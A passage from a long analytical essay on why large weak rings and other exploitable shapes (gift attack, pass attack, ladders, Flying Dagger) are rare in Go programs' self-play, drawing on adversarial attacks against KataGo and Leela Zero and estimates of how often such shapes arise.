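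The network that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained on 56.6 million games, all from before the seeding. If Wu's limit of 0.1 percent were the true rate, 56,600 of those games would have contained a weak ring. The number of seeded games can be estimated from the pace of the public training run. KataGo's training site reports 35.7 million rows of data in one week, a row being one training example taken from a position. The run has averaged about 50 rows per game, which gives roughly 700,000 games a week, or six million in two months. If 0.08 to 0.3 percent of those were seeded, there would have been between 5,000 and 19,000 seeded games. These numbers are rough, because the pace in the winter of 2022–23 may have been different and KataGo discards old games as it trains. But at Wu's limit, KataGo would have learned almost nothing from 56,600 natural examples and then responded within weeks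 to at most about a third as many seeded ones.

That odd result goes away if natural rings were much rarer than a few tenths of a percent, as Wu supposes. It could also go away if networks learn more from a seeded ring than from a natural one, and there are good reasons to think they do. Wu chose the starting positions by hand from the adversary's games. He also spent hours adding contrasting versions, in which the same group had a different number of liberties or a different number of eyes that looked false but were real. Natural rings don't come with such versions. If a ring lives in one version and dies in the other, a network that treats every ring as safe must get one of them wrong.

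The seeds also began with the attack already under way. In RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu reported that most of the early improvement was in positions shortly before the capture. He expected the learning to spread to earlier positions over several generations of networks. Natural self-play could contain a fair number of weak rings and still rarely lead to such an attack, because the attacker shares the defender's misjudgement.

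This limits what the seeding result can prove. Let r be the natural rate of weak rings, and let u be the amount that a natural ring teaches compared with a seeded one. The speed of learning puts a limit on r × u, not on r alone. Suppose "much lower" means at least ten times lower than 0.3 percent. Then

r × u < 0.03 percent

If natural rings are as useful for training as seeded ones, u is 1 and r must be below 0.03 percent, well within Wu's estimated limit. If they are only a tenth as useful, r could be as high as 0.3 percent, three times that limit. Nobody has measured u, so the experiment is good evidence that rings useful for training were very rare in self-play, but weaker evidence that rings of any kind were very rare.

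### Rings that teach nothing

Wu, writing as lightvector, said that many natural rings are alive anyway, so KataGo's wrong rule still predicts the right result. This is a reason to think that u is small. Wu believes the network does something like following a group in every direction and adding up eyes and liberties until it reaches the ends. A large ring has no end, so the network counts the same liberties repeatedly, and a ring with four liberties might look as if it had twelve. This error always makes a ring look safer than it is, so it does no harm if the ring really is safe.

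Two-headed dragons are the clearest case of a network being right for the wrong reason. They are alive, so a rule that overcounts their eyes still classifies them correctly, and training provides no signal that the count is wrong.

The arithmetic of training shows how little such a game teaches. Networks like KataGo's usually learn to predict results with an error measure called cross-entropy, under which the push on a prediction is proportional to

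predicted probability − actual result

where the result is 1 if the ring lives and 0 if the opponent captures it. If the network gives a ring a 99 percent chance of living and it lives, the push is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. If the opponent captures it, the push is 0.99 − 0 = 0.99, which is 99 times as strong. A living ring thus leaves the network almost unchanged, and what change there is makes it slightly more confident that rings are safe. More natural rings of this kind would not have helped KataGo.

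Wang and colleagues found some evidence that the network handles living and doomed rings alike. In a position where the ring was alive, they moved one stone by one point, which opened the ring without changing the status of any group. The two layer-26 signals that had responded when the team broke doomed rings responded here too, though more weakly. As a check, the team moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and the two signals no longer stood out. These results fit Wu's account, but the team tested only one living ring and cautions that these signals may not be the underlying cause of the problem.

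How much this matters depends on what share of natural rings live, which no one has published either. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one game in 1,000 contains a weak ring, four-fifths of these rings survive, and the opponent captures half of the others while the rest escape through later mistakes. One game in 10,000 would then end with a captured ring, or about 5,700 of KataGo's 56.6 million games. These rings would differ in size, eyes and number of liberties, so a rate close to Wu's limit could still leave the network with few useful examples of any one kind.

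### Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo

The evidence on other programs concerns how they judge rings. Wu tested Leela Zero and two other programs that learned by AlphaZero's method, Facebook's ELF OpenGo and the independent copy MiniGo. He set up positions by hand and looked at each network's preferred moves and predicted result. He said all of them "very massively misevaluate" rings, as KataGo did. In RobertJasiek's thread, he dated the tests to about 2020 or 2021, well before the attack on KataGo, and was less sure that he had tested MiniGo. He did not say how many positions he tried.

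RobertJasiek objected that nobody had examined the networks' internal workings, so claims about what they had learned about life and death were guesswork. Wu agreed that his own account was "definitely" not proven. His best evidence came from KataGo's ownership predictions. He could add or remove a connection, an eye or a liberty and see which groups the network then predicted would live, and the big mistake appeared when he closed a ring. AlphaZero's design doesn't predict ownership, so tests of programs that follow it more closely can show that the predicted result is badly wrong, but not directly which stones caused the error.

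Leela Zero's failure to judge cyclic groups is weak evidence that instructive examples were also rare in its self-play games, since one might expect it to have learned from them if they were common. But the failure could also come from the type of network that all these programs share, and the tests cannot separate the two causes.

Wang and colleagues' adversary provides a second kind of test. The team ran it against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo without any further training.

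| Opponent | Search per move | Adversary's wins | Win rate | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | up to 40,000 visits | 8 of 132 | 6.1 percent | about 3 to 12 percent |
| ELF OpenGo | 80,000 rollouts (a similar measure of search) | 5 of 142 | 3.5 percent | about 1 to 8 percent |

At these settings, both programs win most games against KataGo at 128 visits, which Wang and colleagues estimate is already superhuman. A novice-strength opponent should win almost no games against them. The ranges overlap, so the results do not show that Leela Zero is the weaker of the two against this attack.

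The 6.1 percent figure doesn't measure how often Leela Zero builds rings or how badly it judges them, because an adversary trained against KataGo can fail against another program for reasons unrelated to rings. Wu says some programs may happen to prefer moves that make a ring harder to form, but he thinks the adversary's lack of training against the new opponents matters more. Games by a human attacker, who can adjust to the opponent's moves, support him. Kellin Pelrine won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, according to FAR AI. Wang and colleagues also report that other people have used the attack successfully against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

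At least one study has counted shapes in Leela Zero's training games, but it could not have found large rings. 361points' *Patterns And Their Evolution Over Time In Leela-Zero Training Games* (2018) took up to 1,000 games from each version of the network and tracked how often patterns appeared in the 9×9 area at each corner. It kept only patterns of 2 to 12 stones with no outside stones touching them, which excluded even the 16-stone ring around a 3×3 space. The samples were also too small to detect rare rings reliably. If one game in 1,000 contained a weak ring, a sample of 1,000 games would have a 37 percent chance of containing none.

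### The public archives

A direct count could use existing data. KataGo's developers have published the networks and training data from three early runs, and the later public run, called kata1, has its own site. The table's row counts for the early runs come from the network names, which include how much data each network had available.

| Run | Dates | Size | Use for counting natural rings |
|---|---|---|---|
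| g65 | February 2019 | 7 days of training | Early networks, up to barely superhuman |
| g104 | May to June 2019 | about 242 million rows | Stronger networks, before the ring seeding |
| g170, first 117 days | from December 2019 | about 968 million rows | No outside data |
| g170, last 40 days | to June 2020 | about 261 million more rows | Some outside data |
| kata1 | from 28 November 2020 | more than 73 million games and 3.6 billion rows | Includes games seeded with rings from December 2022 |

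The first 117 days of g170 look like the best place to start. The program was already very strong by the end of that period, and its developers did not experiment with outside data until the last 40 days of the run. KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets*, a release note on the networks from those experiments, suggests that they may be slightly weaker in pure self-play because they had to learn shapes that "didn't often come up" when KataGo played only itself. The note doesn't mention rings, but it shows that the developers already knew some shapes were uncommon in self-play.

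If g170 produced about 50 rows per game, as kata1 has, it played around 19 million games in its first 117 days. At Wu's limit of 0.1 percent, up to 19,000 of them would have a weak ring. At 0.005 percent, which is close to the rate of listed cases in professional games, almost 1,000 would. Checking every game at 2 milliseconds per position would take one processor about 110 days, or a hundred processors just over a day.

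Recognising the rings is harder. In *Long cycles in AI play?* (2021), a forum user wanted statistics on another rare event, long repetitions of the whole board. Wu replied that they were fairly rare and suggested waiting until the game files could be downloaded in bulk, then searching them for the result "Void". A game with a ring ends with an ordinary result, so only the ring test will find it.

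A count that uses kata1 should also exclude the seeded games. *Potential rank inflation on OGS* links to one of them, number 34889642, and a reader asked whether such games start after move 100. Keeping only games that begin from an empty board would remove them, along with the opening variations that Wu had added by hand to fix a different weakness. A count of natural rings should also stop before December 2022, because by then the seeded games had changed how KataGo judges rings, which could change how often it builds them in its other games.

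The results would need to be separated by board size and stage of training, because the first networks played almost at random and might make rings for reasons that no strong player would. For each weak ring, the program should also record what the network predicted when the ring closed and whether the ring survived. Counting the confident predictions that turned out to be wrong would give the first measurement of how often self-play produced games from which the network could learn about rings.

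## Other exploited shapes and the different ways in which they are rare

Adversaries and human players have found several weaknesses in strong Go programs besides the misjudging of large rings, and "rare" means something different for each. Sometimes the shape is common, and self-play lacks only a particular order of moves or kind of opponent. Nobody appears to have published a count of any of these weaknesses in self-play, so most of the evidence on frequency is again expert judgement.

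### The gift attack

In the gift attack, KataGo, the victim, gives away two stones for nothing and then cannot capture one in return. The shape has three points in a row, A, B and C. The victim has a stone on B, and A and C are empty. The adversary's stones enclose A and B on their other sides, and the victim's stones enclose C.

1. The victim plays A, making a chain of two stones whose only liberty is C.
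2. The adversary plays C and captures both stones.
3. The victim wants to play B, which would capture the stone on C.

Step 3 would leave one stone on B, with A and C empty, as before step 1. Positional superko, the strictest form of superko, forbids this repetition. The adversary can then play B and keep A as an eye. If its group already had one eye, the group now lives when it should have died. Without the gift, the adversary could not have made this eye, because the victim would have answered a move at A by connecting at C.

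The same shape is usually harmless. If the victim's first stone had been on A and the second on B, step 3 would leave a single stone on B. That position would not have occurred before, so the move would be legal. As in an ordinary ko, a threat elsewhere that the adversary must answer also lifts the ban.

Wu says that such shapes come up reasonably often in real games, in an order that makes superko irrelevant. He also says that the choice of superko rule matters in fewer than one position in a thousand. Both claims are impressions rather than counts. He did test the network by changing the superko rule in positions from the attack, and its predictions stayed the same. His best guess is that the network learned from the harmless cases that the shape is always harmless.

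KataGo's training makes the exception even rarer because Wu varied the ko rule at random between self-play games. Simple ko allows the recapture, and so does situational superko, which forbids a repetition only if the same player is to move. The network can therefore learn this only from games that use positional superko. One of its inputs marks points where superko forbids a move, but at step 1 there is nothing to recapture yet, so the mark appears only two moves later.

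In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, the gift adversary won 91 percent of games against KataGo's strongest network of December 2023 when that network used 512 visits. Training the adversary took 6 percent as much computing power as training the victim. The attack works much less well against deeper search, probably because the whole mistake is only two or three moves long. At 512 visits, the search is still spread across the board and may examine too little of the line that refutes the gift.

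A sample game in *Positional adversarial training* shows that the shape can occur often without doing harm. KataGo first offered two stones at move 206, and did so repeatedly over the following moves, on two parts of the board. The gifts became dangerous only after the adversary made an eye at the top at move 263. KataGo's gift at move 344 brought the adversary's group back to life. A second such gift on the left, at move 366, decided the game, which the adversary won by 10.5 points.

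Kellin Pelrine copied the attack by hand against KataGo at one visit. He turned down the first gift because KataGo could have made a threat and then recaptured. Several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. He could still build the right positions, but KataGo did not offer the stones.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack to KataGo's training. By May, the same adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits, which puts its true win rate below about 1.5 percent. A new adversary still beat the May network with a ring, but its training had started from an earlier ring attacker, so its wins don't show whether other versions of the gift would work. The weakness existed before 2023. Wu found that many older networks also misjudge the gift adversary's positions, although it does poorly against them.

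### Large groups short of liberties

Before the adversary learned to attack rings, it exploited a different shape. Wang and colleagues sampled its games at intervals during its 545 million training steps. At around 220 million steps, it was beating a version of KataGo that played without search by luring it into building a large group with few liberties. Around the group, the adversary set up many kos and left many single stones in atari. KataGo often lost by filling one of its own last two liberties to connect two groups, which let the adversary capture the connected stones on the next move.

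The group was sometimes a ring but more often not, so a large group can be misjudged without one. Perhaps the stones in atari make the group look safer than it is, since capturing any of them would gain a liberty. (A later adversary also leaves many stones in atari, but it attacks rings.)

Kos and stones in atari are common in Go, but it is unusual to have so many of them at once around a large group that is running out of liberties. To set this up, the adversary gave KataGo most of the board, which a player trying to win would not normally do. The victim also has to leave many easy captures unplayed. An early, much weaker KataGo network did better against this attack than later ones, apparently because it made more defensive moves when far ahead. Many of those moves captured stones in atari and happened to save the group.

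A comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* points to a related weakness in Leela Zero, which in some positions fails to detect that a large group is in atari. According to Wang and colleagues, the known failures of this kind involve very large groups in slightly unusual situations that an intermediate human player would judge correctly. The combination of large size and danger is the rare feature, since small groups short of liberties are common and cause little trouble.

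KataGo receives liberty counts as an input, which separately mark stones with one, two or three liberties. Wang and colleagues say this reduces the problem, but the networks that lost to the trap already had this input. The counts describe the current board, while the fatal mistake is a move that reduces a group from two liberties to one. A short search can find the capture that follows. At 4,096 visits, KataGo lost almost no games to this version of the adversary. By about 270 million steps, the adversary had mostly switched to rings.

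### The pass attack

The first successful adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It took one corner and scattered a few stones through the rest of the board, where KataGo was much stronger. KataGo passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. In a game between people, the players would normally agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them. If they disagreed, they would play on or ask a referee.

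The matches used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, a simple rule set for computer Go. Under these rules, stones left on the board count as alive, and an empty area that touches both colours belongs to neither player. The version KataGo uses automatically removes enemy stones only if they are inside a group that passes Benson's test. KataGo's groups did not pass, so the scattered stones cancelled most of its territory.

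KataGo has optional settings that make it pass more like a human, but the team had switched them off. KataGo lost under the rules it was trained and set to use. Wu estimated that these rules accounted for a few percent of its training data, or as much as 10 to 20 percent counting close variants. Even 3 percent of 56.6 million games would be 1.7 million, so the scoring rule itself was not rare.

The opponent made these games unusual. KataGo, playing without search, passed and lost in 247 of 250 games against the adversary. After its last move it predicted, on average, that it would win by 134.5 points, although it was one move away from losing by about 86. The adversary's own network predicted the scores accurately, so a network can learn to judge these positions. Wang and colleagues suggest that KataGo failed because the games were so different from its self-play.

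Much cruder opponents also won games. A script that played random legal moves, starting from the edge, won 45 percent of its games as White against the strongest KataGo network without search. An earlier network lost every game to an opponent that played at random. These scripts usually won because of komi, the points White receives for moving second. In normal self-play, neither side plays like this once training is well under way.

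A little search nearly removes the weakness. When KataGo searched with eight visits, the trained adversary won 15 percent of games if it modelled KataGo as not searching, and 88 percent if it modelled the search correctly. Even with the correct model, it won only 8 percent at 16 visits, and the attack no longer worked at 32.

Mirror Go, in which one player copies the other's moves across the board, is also rare because it requires a kind of opponent that KataGo's normal training does not usually include. But the game is long, and a generally good move often breaks the symmetry, so Wang and colleagues describe mirror Go as an occasional way to win rather than a consistent weakness.

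### Ladders

Ladders are a standard tactic that beginners learn. The attacker puts a chain in atari, the defender extends it to gain a second liberty, and the attacker puts it in atari again from the other side. This repeats along a diagonal. The attacker captures the chain if it runs into the edge or enemy stones, but if it reaches a friendly stone, it escapes and usually leaves the attacker's stones badly exposed. A ladder can run for dozens of moves, and a single stone on the far side of the board can decide it.

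Programs have misjudged ladders despite this familiarity. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo often mishandled them. In *How LZ reads out ladders*, a forum user tested seven Leela Zero networks at 2,000 playouts a move, a measure of search similar to visits. The earliest network, trained on about 1.5 million self-play games, could challenge strong amateurs but failed both versions of the first test position. Many of the lines it examined gave atari from the wrong side.

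A complete ladder may be much rarer than its opening moves. If both players know that a ladder works, the defender has little reason to run, and if both know that it fails, the attacker has little reason to start. Ladders may also go unplayed when neither side can tell whether they work. In *Leela Zero Stuck* (2018), a forum thread, Bill Spight suggested that this "mutual blindness" might keep Leela Zero from learning.

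Spight also asked how often nearly random play would produce the next step of a ladder. The chance of completing a ladder falls quickly with its length. If each player found the right move 90 percent of the time, they would complete a 30-move ladder 0.9^30, or about 4 percent, of the time. This is only an illustration, but it shows how a program's self-play could include many ladders that are started but very few that are completed.

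Wang and colleagues say that programs make ladder mistakes even with thousands of playouts per move, especially early in the game. Ladders should be easy to search, since each side has only one sensible move at most steps, but the program must follow that one line to its end while also examining other moves.

Wu avoided the problem by using separate code to work out ladders for KataGo, marking the stones an opponent could capture in one and the moves that would capture them. In short training runs, Wu removed these marks together with the other Go-specific inputs and some small endgame optimisations. The weaker version finished 161 Elo points behind, a gap at which the stronger side should win about 72 percent of games, and the full version reached the weaker one's level in about two-thirds of the training time. Wu did not test the ladder marks separately from the other features, so we can't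 tell from this experiment how much of the gain came from them.

### Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger

The Flying Dagger, a corner opening named after the Chinese professional Mi Yuting, is well known, but some of its variations are extremely complicated and require unusual moves to avoid a disadvantage. A program can play the usual variations many times and rarely reach the difficult ones, so a count of games with the opening would not reveal the problem. Search may not correct this if the network assigns the key moves a low probability.

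In 2020, near the end of its third major training run, KataGo's developers added many of these variations by hand. According to KataGo's release note, some self-play games began from outside positions, and others included "hint" positions, where the program had to look more deeply at a possible good move it might otherwise ignore. Human and other outside data supplied roughly 5 to 10 percent of these starting and hint positions in training, though not all of them came from the Flying Dagger.

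According to the release note, KataGo was expected to understand the opening much better, though perhaps still imperfectly. Its general strength hardly changed at first. KataGo's training history lists its 40-block network at 1,687 just before the outside data was added and 1,690 about four weeks later. Large gains came afterwards, mainly from a change in the learning rate. A program can therefore have a serious gap in a famous opening without much effect on its results against similar programs, so self-play does little to correct it.

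Like ladders, the Flying Dagger is evidence against a simple rule that programs understand whatever is common.

### Triple ko and other repeating positions

Repeating positions are rare in a more ordinary sense, but there is no clear evidence that KataGo misjudges them. For games without superko, KataGo's network predicts "no result" separately from a win or a loss, so its training accounts for that outcome.

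In the 2021 thread *Long cycles in AI play?*, Wu told a forum user that long repetitions were fairly rare in AI games. The user expected them to become more common as programs improved, because a losing player would get better at finding repetitions to escape defeat. Wu thought this might be true for a time, but that repetitions must eventually disappear as play approaches perfection if one side can win with perfect play while avoiding them. He said they never seem to become common on a 7×7 board, even though one can construct positions there in which both players must repeat to avoid losing.

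Professional games provide better numbers for quadruple ko, in which four kos keep the game going. The writer John Fairbairn, replying to tundra in *A double ko seki in a game between two professional 9-dans*, cited an estimate by the Nihon Ki-in, a Japanese professional association, of one quadruple ko per 8,000 games. He said GoGoD contained about 30 or more. The collection then held between 90,000 and 125,000 games, so 30 cases would be one in 3,000 to 4,200, at least roughly twice the estimated rate. Even this count is uncertain because experts can disagree about whether all four kos matter.

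GoGoD's quadruple kos outnumber the five professional rings on Brouwer's list by about six to one. The comparison is rough because a repetition attracts attention when it leaves a game without a winner, while a ring may go unnoticed. Even repetitions can go unreported. A 1974 quadruple ko between Hotta Yozo and Kubo Katsuaki, which came after 111 moves of mirror Go, was not published until 1989.

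Most professional examples seem to need a close game as well as the right shape. In 1977, Yamabe Toshiro and Miyamoto Naoki reached a position with two ordinary kos and a double ko, a pair of kos that can supply endless threats. If each player had taken one ordinary ko, Yamabe would have won by half a point, so Miyamoto used the double ko to keep fighting for both ordinary kos. Yamabe could not give up both without losing. In a game with a larger lead, one player could have given up a ko.

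Incentives can also change how often kos prolong a game. During training, the gift adversary learned to extend games with ko fights until they reached the 900-move limit, though not necessarily by repeating whole-board positions. After the researchers began counting such games as losses, the share of games that reached the limit fell from 59 to 22 percent, and a heavier penalty reduced it to zero. A low rate of long ko fights in ordinary games is therefore a poor guide to how often an opponent with different aims can produce them.

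| Shape or tactic | What is rare | Evidence on frequency | How far search helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift attack | The order of moves that makes superko matter, with a group's life at stake | Wu's impression: the shape is fairly common, but the superko rule matters in fewer than 1 position in 1,000 | A great deal at high visits, though the adversary won 91 percent at 512 |
| Large group short of liberties | Many kos and stones in atari around one large group | No estimate | Almost completely at 4,096 visits |
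| Pass attack | An opponent who scatters stones and then passes | No estimate for the positions; the scoring rule was in at least a few percent of training data | Completely at 32 visits in the tests |
| Ladder | Probably the full sequence played to its end | Common enough to teach to beginners; no count of completed ladders | Only partly; errors remain at thousands of playouts |
| Flying Dagger | Difficult branches that need unusual moves | A well-known opening; no count of the branches | No measurement; developers added variations and hints |
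| Repeating positions | Several kos that neither player can give up | Quadruple ko: an estimated 1 in 8,000 professional games, or about 1 in 3,000 to 4,200 in GoGoD | No known misjudgement to correct |

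## The case that strong play avoids these shapes

Large weak rings may be rare in self-play and professional games for the same reason other bad moves are, which is that good players have no reason to make them. If so, a program that seldom encounters these rings isn't missing anything a strong opponent would play.

### Why two strong players seldom reach a ring

Enclosing a 3×3 territory takes six stones in a corner, nine on a side and twelve in the centre, because the edge of the board serves as part of the boundary. Strong players therefore tend to start in the corners and along the sides. When they surround a group there, their stones usually form a wall that holds it against the edge rather than a ring.

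For Black to end up with a large weak ring, three unusual things must happen in one game:

1. White leaves a weak group in an area that Black dominates, far enough from the edge for Black to go all the way round it.
2. Black does go all the way round, although a few well-placed stones would usually be enough to stop White from living or escaping.
3. White surrounds Black's stones from outside, and Black neither connects them to another group, nor makes two eyes, nor captures the stones inside.

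Each of these leaves the player who allows it worse off. If each happened in one game in ten, independently of the others, all three would happen in one game in 1,000, which is Wu's upper limit for weak rings. The one-in-ten figures are invented, but they show that rings could be this rare even if no player had learned to avoid them.

Weak rings appear to be rare in both professional games and KataGo's games, even though professionals learn from teachers, books and other people's games, while KataGo started from random moves. This supports the argument that strong play avoids these shapes. An accident of self-play could not explain why they were already rare in the professional games of the 1960s.

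However, this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two rates were not measured separately. Wu's estimate for self-play rests partly on his impression of professional games. Recent professional games are also not fully independent of KataGo, because many professionals have used it as a playing partner and analysis tool since 2019, as Wang and colleagues note.

### What "avoids" can mean

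The claim that strong players avoid rings can mean that both players find the shape inefficient, that the ring's owner sees the danger, or that the player inside the ring stops adding stones to a lost group. Each meaning leads to different expectations about other kinds of player.

| Claim | Weaker players should ... | An opponent who wants a ring should ... |
|---|---|---|
| Both players find the shape inefficient | make more rings, because they waste more moves | often fail, because a strong owner will not waste moves as well |
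| The ring's owner sees the danger | leave more rings undefended | fail, because a strong owner will not form the ring or will secure it in time |
| The player inside gives up a lost group | make more rings, because they keep adding to lost groups | succeed whenever the other player is happy to surround the group |

Ordinary games between strong players cannot distinguish these three claims, because each would make rings rare. Attack games can, because one player tries to bring about a ring while the other tries to play well.

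### An attack game, move by move

Wang and colleagues present one annotated attack game as typical. Kellin Pelrine, a 6-dan player, analyzed it, and the full record is on the team's web page *Game analysis*. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits a move and the hand-written passing rule. White was a slightly earlier version of the ring adversary.

| Move | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 | White had played poor moves from the start. KataGo put its own chance of winning above 90 percent, and a strong human would also have had a large advantage. |
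| 20 | White began a square group of four stones in one quarter of the board, which looked dead by normal standards. Elsewhere it mostly played on the second and third lines and left the centre to Black. |
| 74 | White began to use the "dead" stones. Over more than 100 moves, it surrounded Black's stones in the top left and led Black into forming a ring. |
| 189 | White made the ring impossible to save. Until then Black could have rescued it with a simple move and won by a huge margin. |
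| 298 | The game ended, and White won by 83.5 points. |

White's half of the inefficiency claim fits this game well. A later adversary, in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, wasted moves even more openly by passing for its first few turns. It still won 91 percent of games with a ring attack, against a KataGo network that had trained against such attacks in nine rounds and used 512 visits. (A KataGo setting stopped the network from passing in reply, which could have won the games where it was White at once.)

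Black's play does not fit the claim that strong play avoids these shapes. KataGo, playing Black, was far ahead while it surrounded White's stones, and it gained influence over the centre. The team suspects that White's low moves help the attack because they make Black so strong in the centre that it leaves several of White's later moves there unanswered.

The weakest claim is that the owner of the stones sees the danger. Black had more than 50 turns between moves 74 and 189 to secure its stones. Pelrine thought that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found a saving move.

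In another game on the same page, KataGo used 4,096 visits and detected the threat at some moves, only to miss it again a few moves later. It estimated its chance of winning at 91 percent at move 248, less than 1 percent at move 250 and more than 99 percent at move 254. The estimate fell and recovered once more before falling for the last time at move 272, one move before the adversary captured the group.

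The claim about lost groups is the strongest. White kept playing around stones that a strong player would have given up as lost, and Black willingly surrounded them. But those stones were lost only if Black's ring was safe. A player who overestimates the ring's safety will give up the group inside too early, and in self-play both sides overestimate it.

Some rings form without a lost group. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* describes how the attack changed over nine rounds of training. In the first round, the adversary often put a small living group inside the ring. In rounds four to six, it claimed territory, with the group that would end up inside the ring at the edge, and let KataGo enter. KataGo then cut that group off and formed the ring around it. Here the ring's owner was the invader, so step 1 of the avoidance argument describes only one way to reach the shape.

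### The games that the adversary lost

The adversary's wins alone could be misleading, because KataGo might have avoided the ring in the games it won. Wang and colleagues examined ten games that KataGo won and found a ring, or a ring missing one stone, in all ten. They think KataGo's network probably treats complete rings and rings missing one stone alike. The ring in the annotated game was also one stone short when KataGo misjudged it at move 189.

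If KataGo forms a ring, or comes within a stone of one, in a fraction q of the games it wins, the chance of finding this in all ten games is q^10, which is below 5 percent unless q is at least 74 percent. The adversary's wins nearly always involve a ring, so KataGo probably forms a ring or near-ring in at least three-quarters of all its games against the adversary. That is several hundred times Wu's limit for ordinary games, though the comparison is rough because the three-quarters figure includes near-rings and assumes that the ten games are a fair sample. KataGo's network was frozen during the attack, so the adversary's choices must account for most of the difference.

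In four of the ten games, the adversary could have captured the ring at once, or on its next turn with correct play, but KataGo saved it. This happened partly because the adversary's search predicted KataGo's replies as if KataGo did not look ahead, so it predicted no defence and the adversary delayed the capture. In the other six games, KataGo broke out by capturing some of the surrounding stones or by connecting to another of its groups.

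These escapes are weak evidence that KataGo detected the danger. Wang and colleagues point out that most of the moves that broke the encirclement were also normal ways to finish a game with a large lead. In every case KataGo had first allowed the shape to form, so at most it avoided losing a ring.

### A human attacker

Pelrine plays well, so his wins by hand remove most of the doubt about whether KataGo loses because of the rings or because the adversary's odd moves confuse it in other ways. He built a group for the program to surround, surrounded the resulting ring, and made its capture certain before the program defended. He also had to take enough points elsewhere for the capture to decide the game.

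| Opponent | Inside group or frame of the ring in place | Ring surrounded | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 100,000 visits | move 36 | move 122 | resigned at move 210 |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | move 61 | move 156 | resigned at move 199 |
| JBXKata005, a KataGo bot on the server KGS | move 41 | move 133 | resigned after losing the ring at move 237 |
| The same bot with nine handicap stones | move 38 | move 141 | resigned at move 227 |

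At move 95 of the game against KataGo, Pelrine had arranged the stones so that Black's best move was to fill the gap in the ring. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that both players find the shape inefficient. Closing the ring can be a good move, and the mistake comes later, when its owner fails to protect it. A commenter on *Go has been un-solved* argued that a program could not win at Go if it never made rings.

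Handicap stones are free moves at the start of the game. Pelrine beat JBXKata005 after giving it three, five and nine of them. According to FAR AI, a top professional given nine would win virtually every game against any opponent. A program so far ahead could easily make a few extra moves to protect its stones without losing its lead.

The large handicap made the attack slightly harder to set up, because the bot's stones surrounded Pelrine's from the beginning. At move 141 his encirclement was complete but had many gaps, and the bot could easily have lived inside it or captured key stones, but did neither. In his 15 games against this bot without a handicap, Pelrine captured a ring every time, including in the one game he lost, where the bot still had enough points to win.

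Training on rings did not reliably stop KataGo from forming them. Pelrine also attacked a network from December 2023, which had trained for a year on games seeded with rings. One version of the attack took him more than 20 attempts to pull off at 512 visits, but with a larger ring he won on his third attempt at 4,096 visits.

### Weaker players can be harder to trap

Wang and colleagues' ring adversary did well against a KataGo network from partway through training, but not against a much earlier and weaker one. This is some evidence against the idea that strength helps a ring's owner see the danger, which would make weaker players easier to trap. The result may be partly because the adversary had moved on from the early network during its own training, and the team thinks that each version has its own weaknesses.

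*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* offers a possible reason. Some beginners rush to capture stones that the opponent could not save anyway. These captures waste moves, but they also remove stones that an attacker might use later. As these players improve, they stop making the extra captures and lose that protection. The early KataGo network's unnecessary captures similarly protected it against the attack on large groups short of liberties.

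Because efficient play avoids wasted moves, the player inside a ring has little reason to add to a group that looks lost, and the ring's owner has little reason to use a move to capture it. If the owner never removes the stones inside, the ring can stay vulnerable for a hundred moves.

The same study tracked a program trained with KataGo's method but using a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. As it trained, the program became stronger at ordinary Go but lost more often to the original ring adversary. A smaller program with KataGo's usual type of network followed the same pattern, and neither showed any sign of avoiding the trap as it improved.

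By contrast, a human amateur can defend against these attacks virtually every time, according to the study, by capturing the group inside before the opponent captures the ring. This is an expert's judgement rather than a measured rate, but the adversary's results against people are consistent with it. Tony Wang, a novice and one of the researchers, beat the strongest ring adversary by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another.

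Professionals can presumably see the danger at least as well, and several of the rings in their recorded games survived because the owner found the one move that saved them. Rings may therefore be rare in professional games partly because players protect their stones, and rare in KataGo's games for some other reason. Similar rates do not show that professionals and KataGo judge the shape in the same way.

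The avoidance argument holds only for the ring owner's opponents. Strong players do not steer towards the inside of a ring, because doing so means using moves on stones that look lost. KataGo does not avoid forming rings itself. It almost never gets the chance in ordinary games, but it usually forms one when an opponent allows it.

Programs may differ in how readily they form rings, as Wu suggested when comparing KataGo with Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. A low rate of rings can therefore be a matter of style, and a program that rarely forms them may still lose the ones it does form.

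### Deeper search and fewer rings

The adversary wins less often when KataGo searches more, taking 82 percent of games at a million visits and 72 percent at ten million. Wang and colleagues caution that search may not help KataGo judge rings, and may only make it less inclined to form them. Deeper search also makes KataGo's replies harder for the adversary to predict.

To test judgement separately, the team took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. They then gave KataGo more visits and checked whether it ranked a winning move first.

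| Visits | Positions solved, out of ten |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 |
| 50,000 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 5 |
| 250,000 | 7 |
| 500,000 | 8 |

The threatened group was already on the board in these positions, so forming fewer rings cannot explain the improvement. Search does help KataGo find the right move, but these positions came from an earlier version of the adversary, which had trained against at most 256 visits. In 25 of the final version's wins against KataGo at ten million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it, compared with 6.4 in 25 of the earlier version's wins against lower search. The team also tested five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, and KataGo chose a losing move in all five even with a billion visits.

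The results at a million visits also limit how much KataGo's choice of moves could matter. The adversary lost nine of 50 games, and in five of those it had trapped a ring and then made a mistake that let it escape. If its 41 wins also came from rings, KataGo formed one in at least 46 of the 50 games, and at most four of the losses could have happened because no ring appeared. At ten million visits, the same assumption gives a ring in at least 36 of 50 games.

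## The case that self-play does not explore them

KataGo readily forms rings when an opponent leads it into them, so rings must be rare in self-play partly because self-play has no such opponent. The same network plays both sides, so if it rates a ring as safe, it has no reason to attack the ring as White or protect it as Black. The ring stays on the board until the end, and the game adds another example of a surviving ring to the training data.

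### A mistake that both players share

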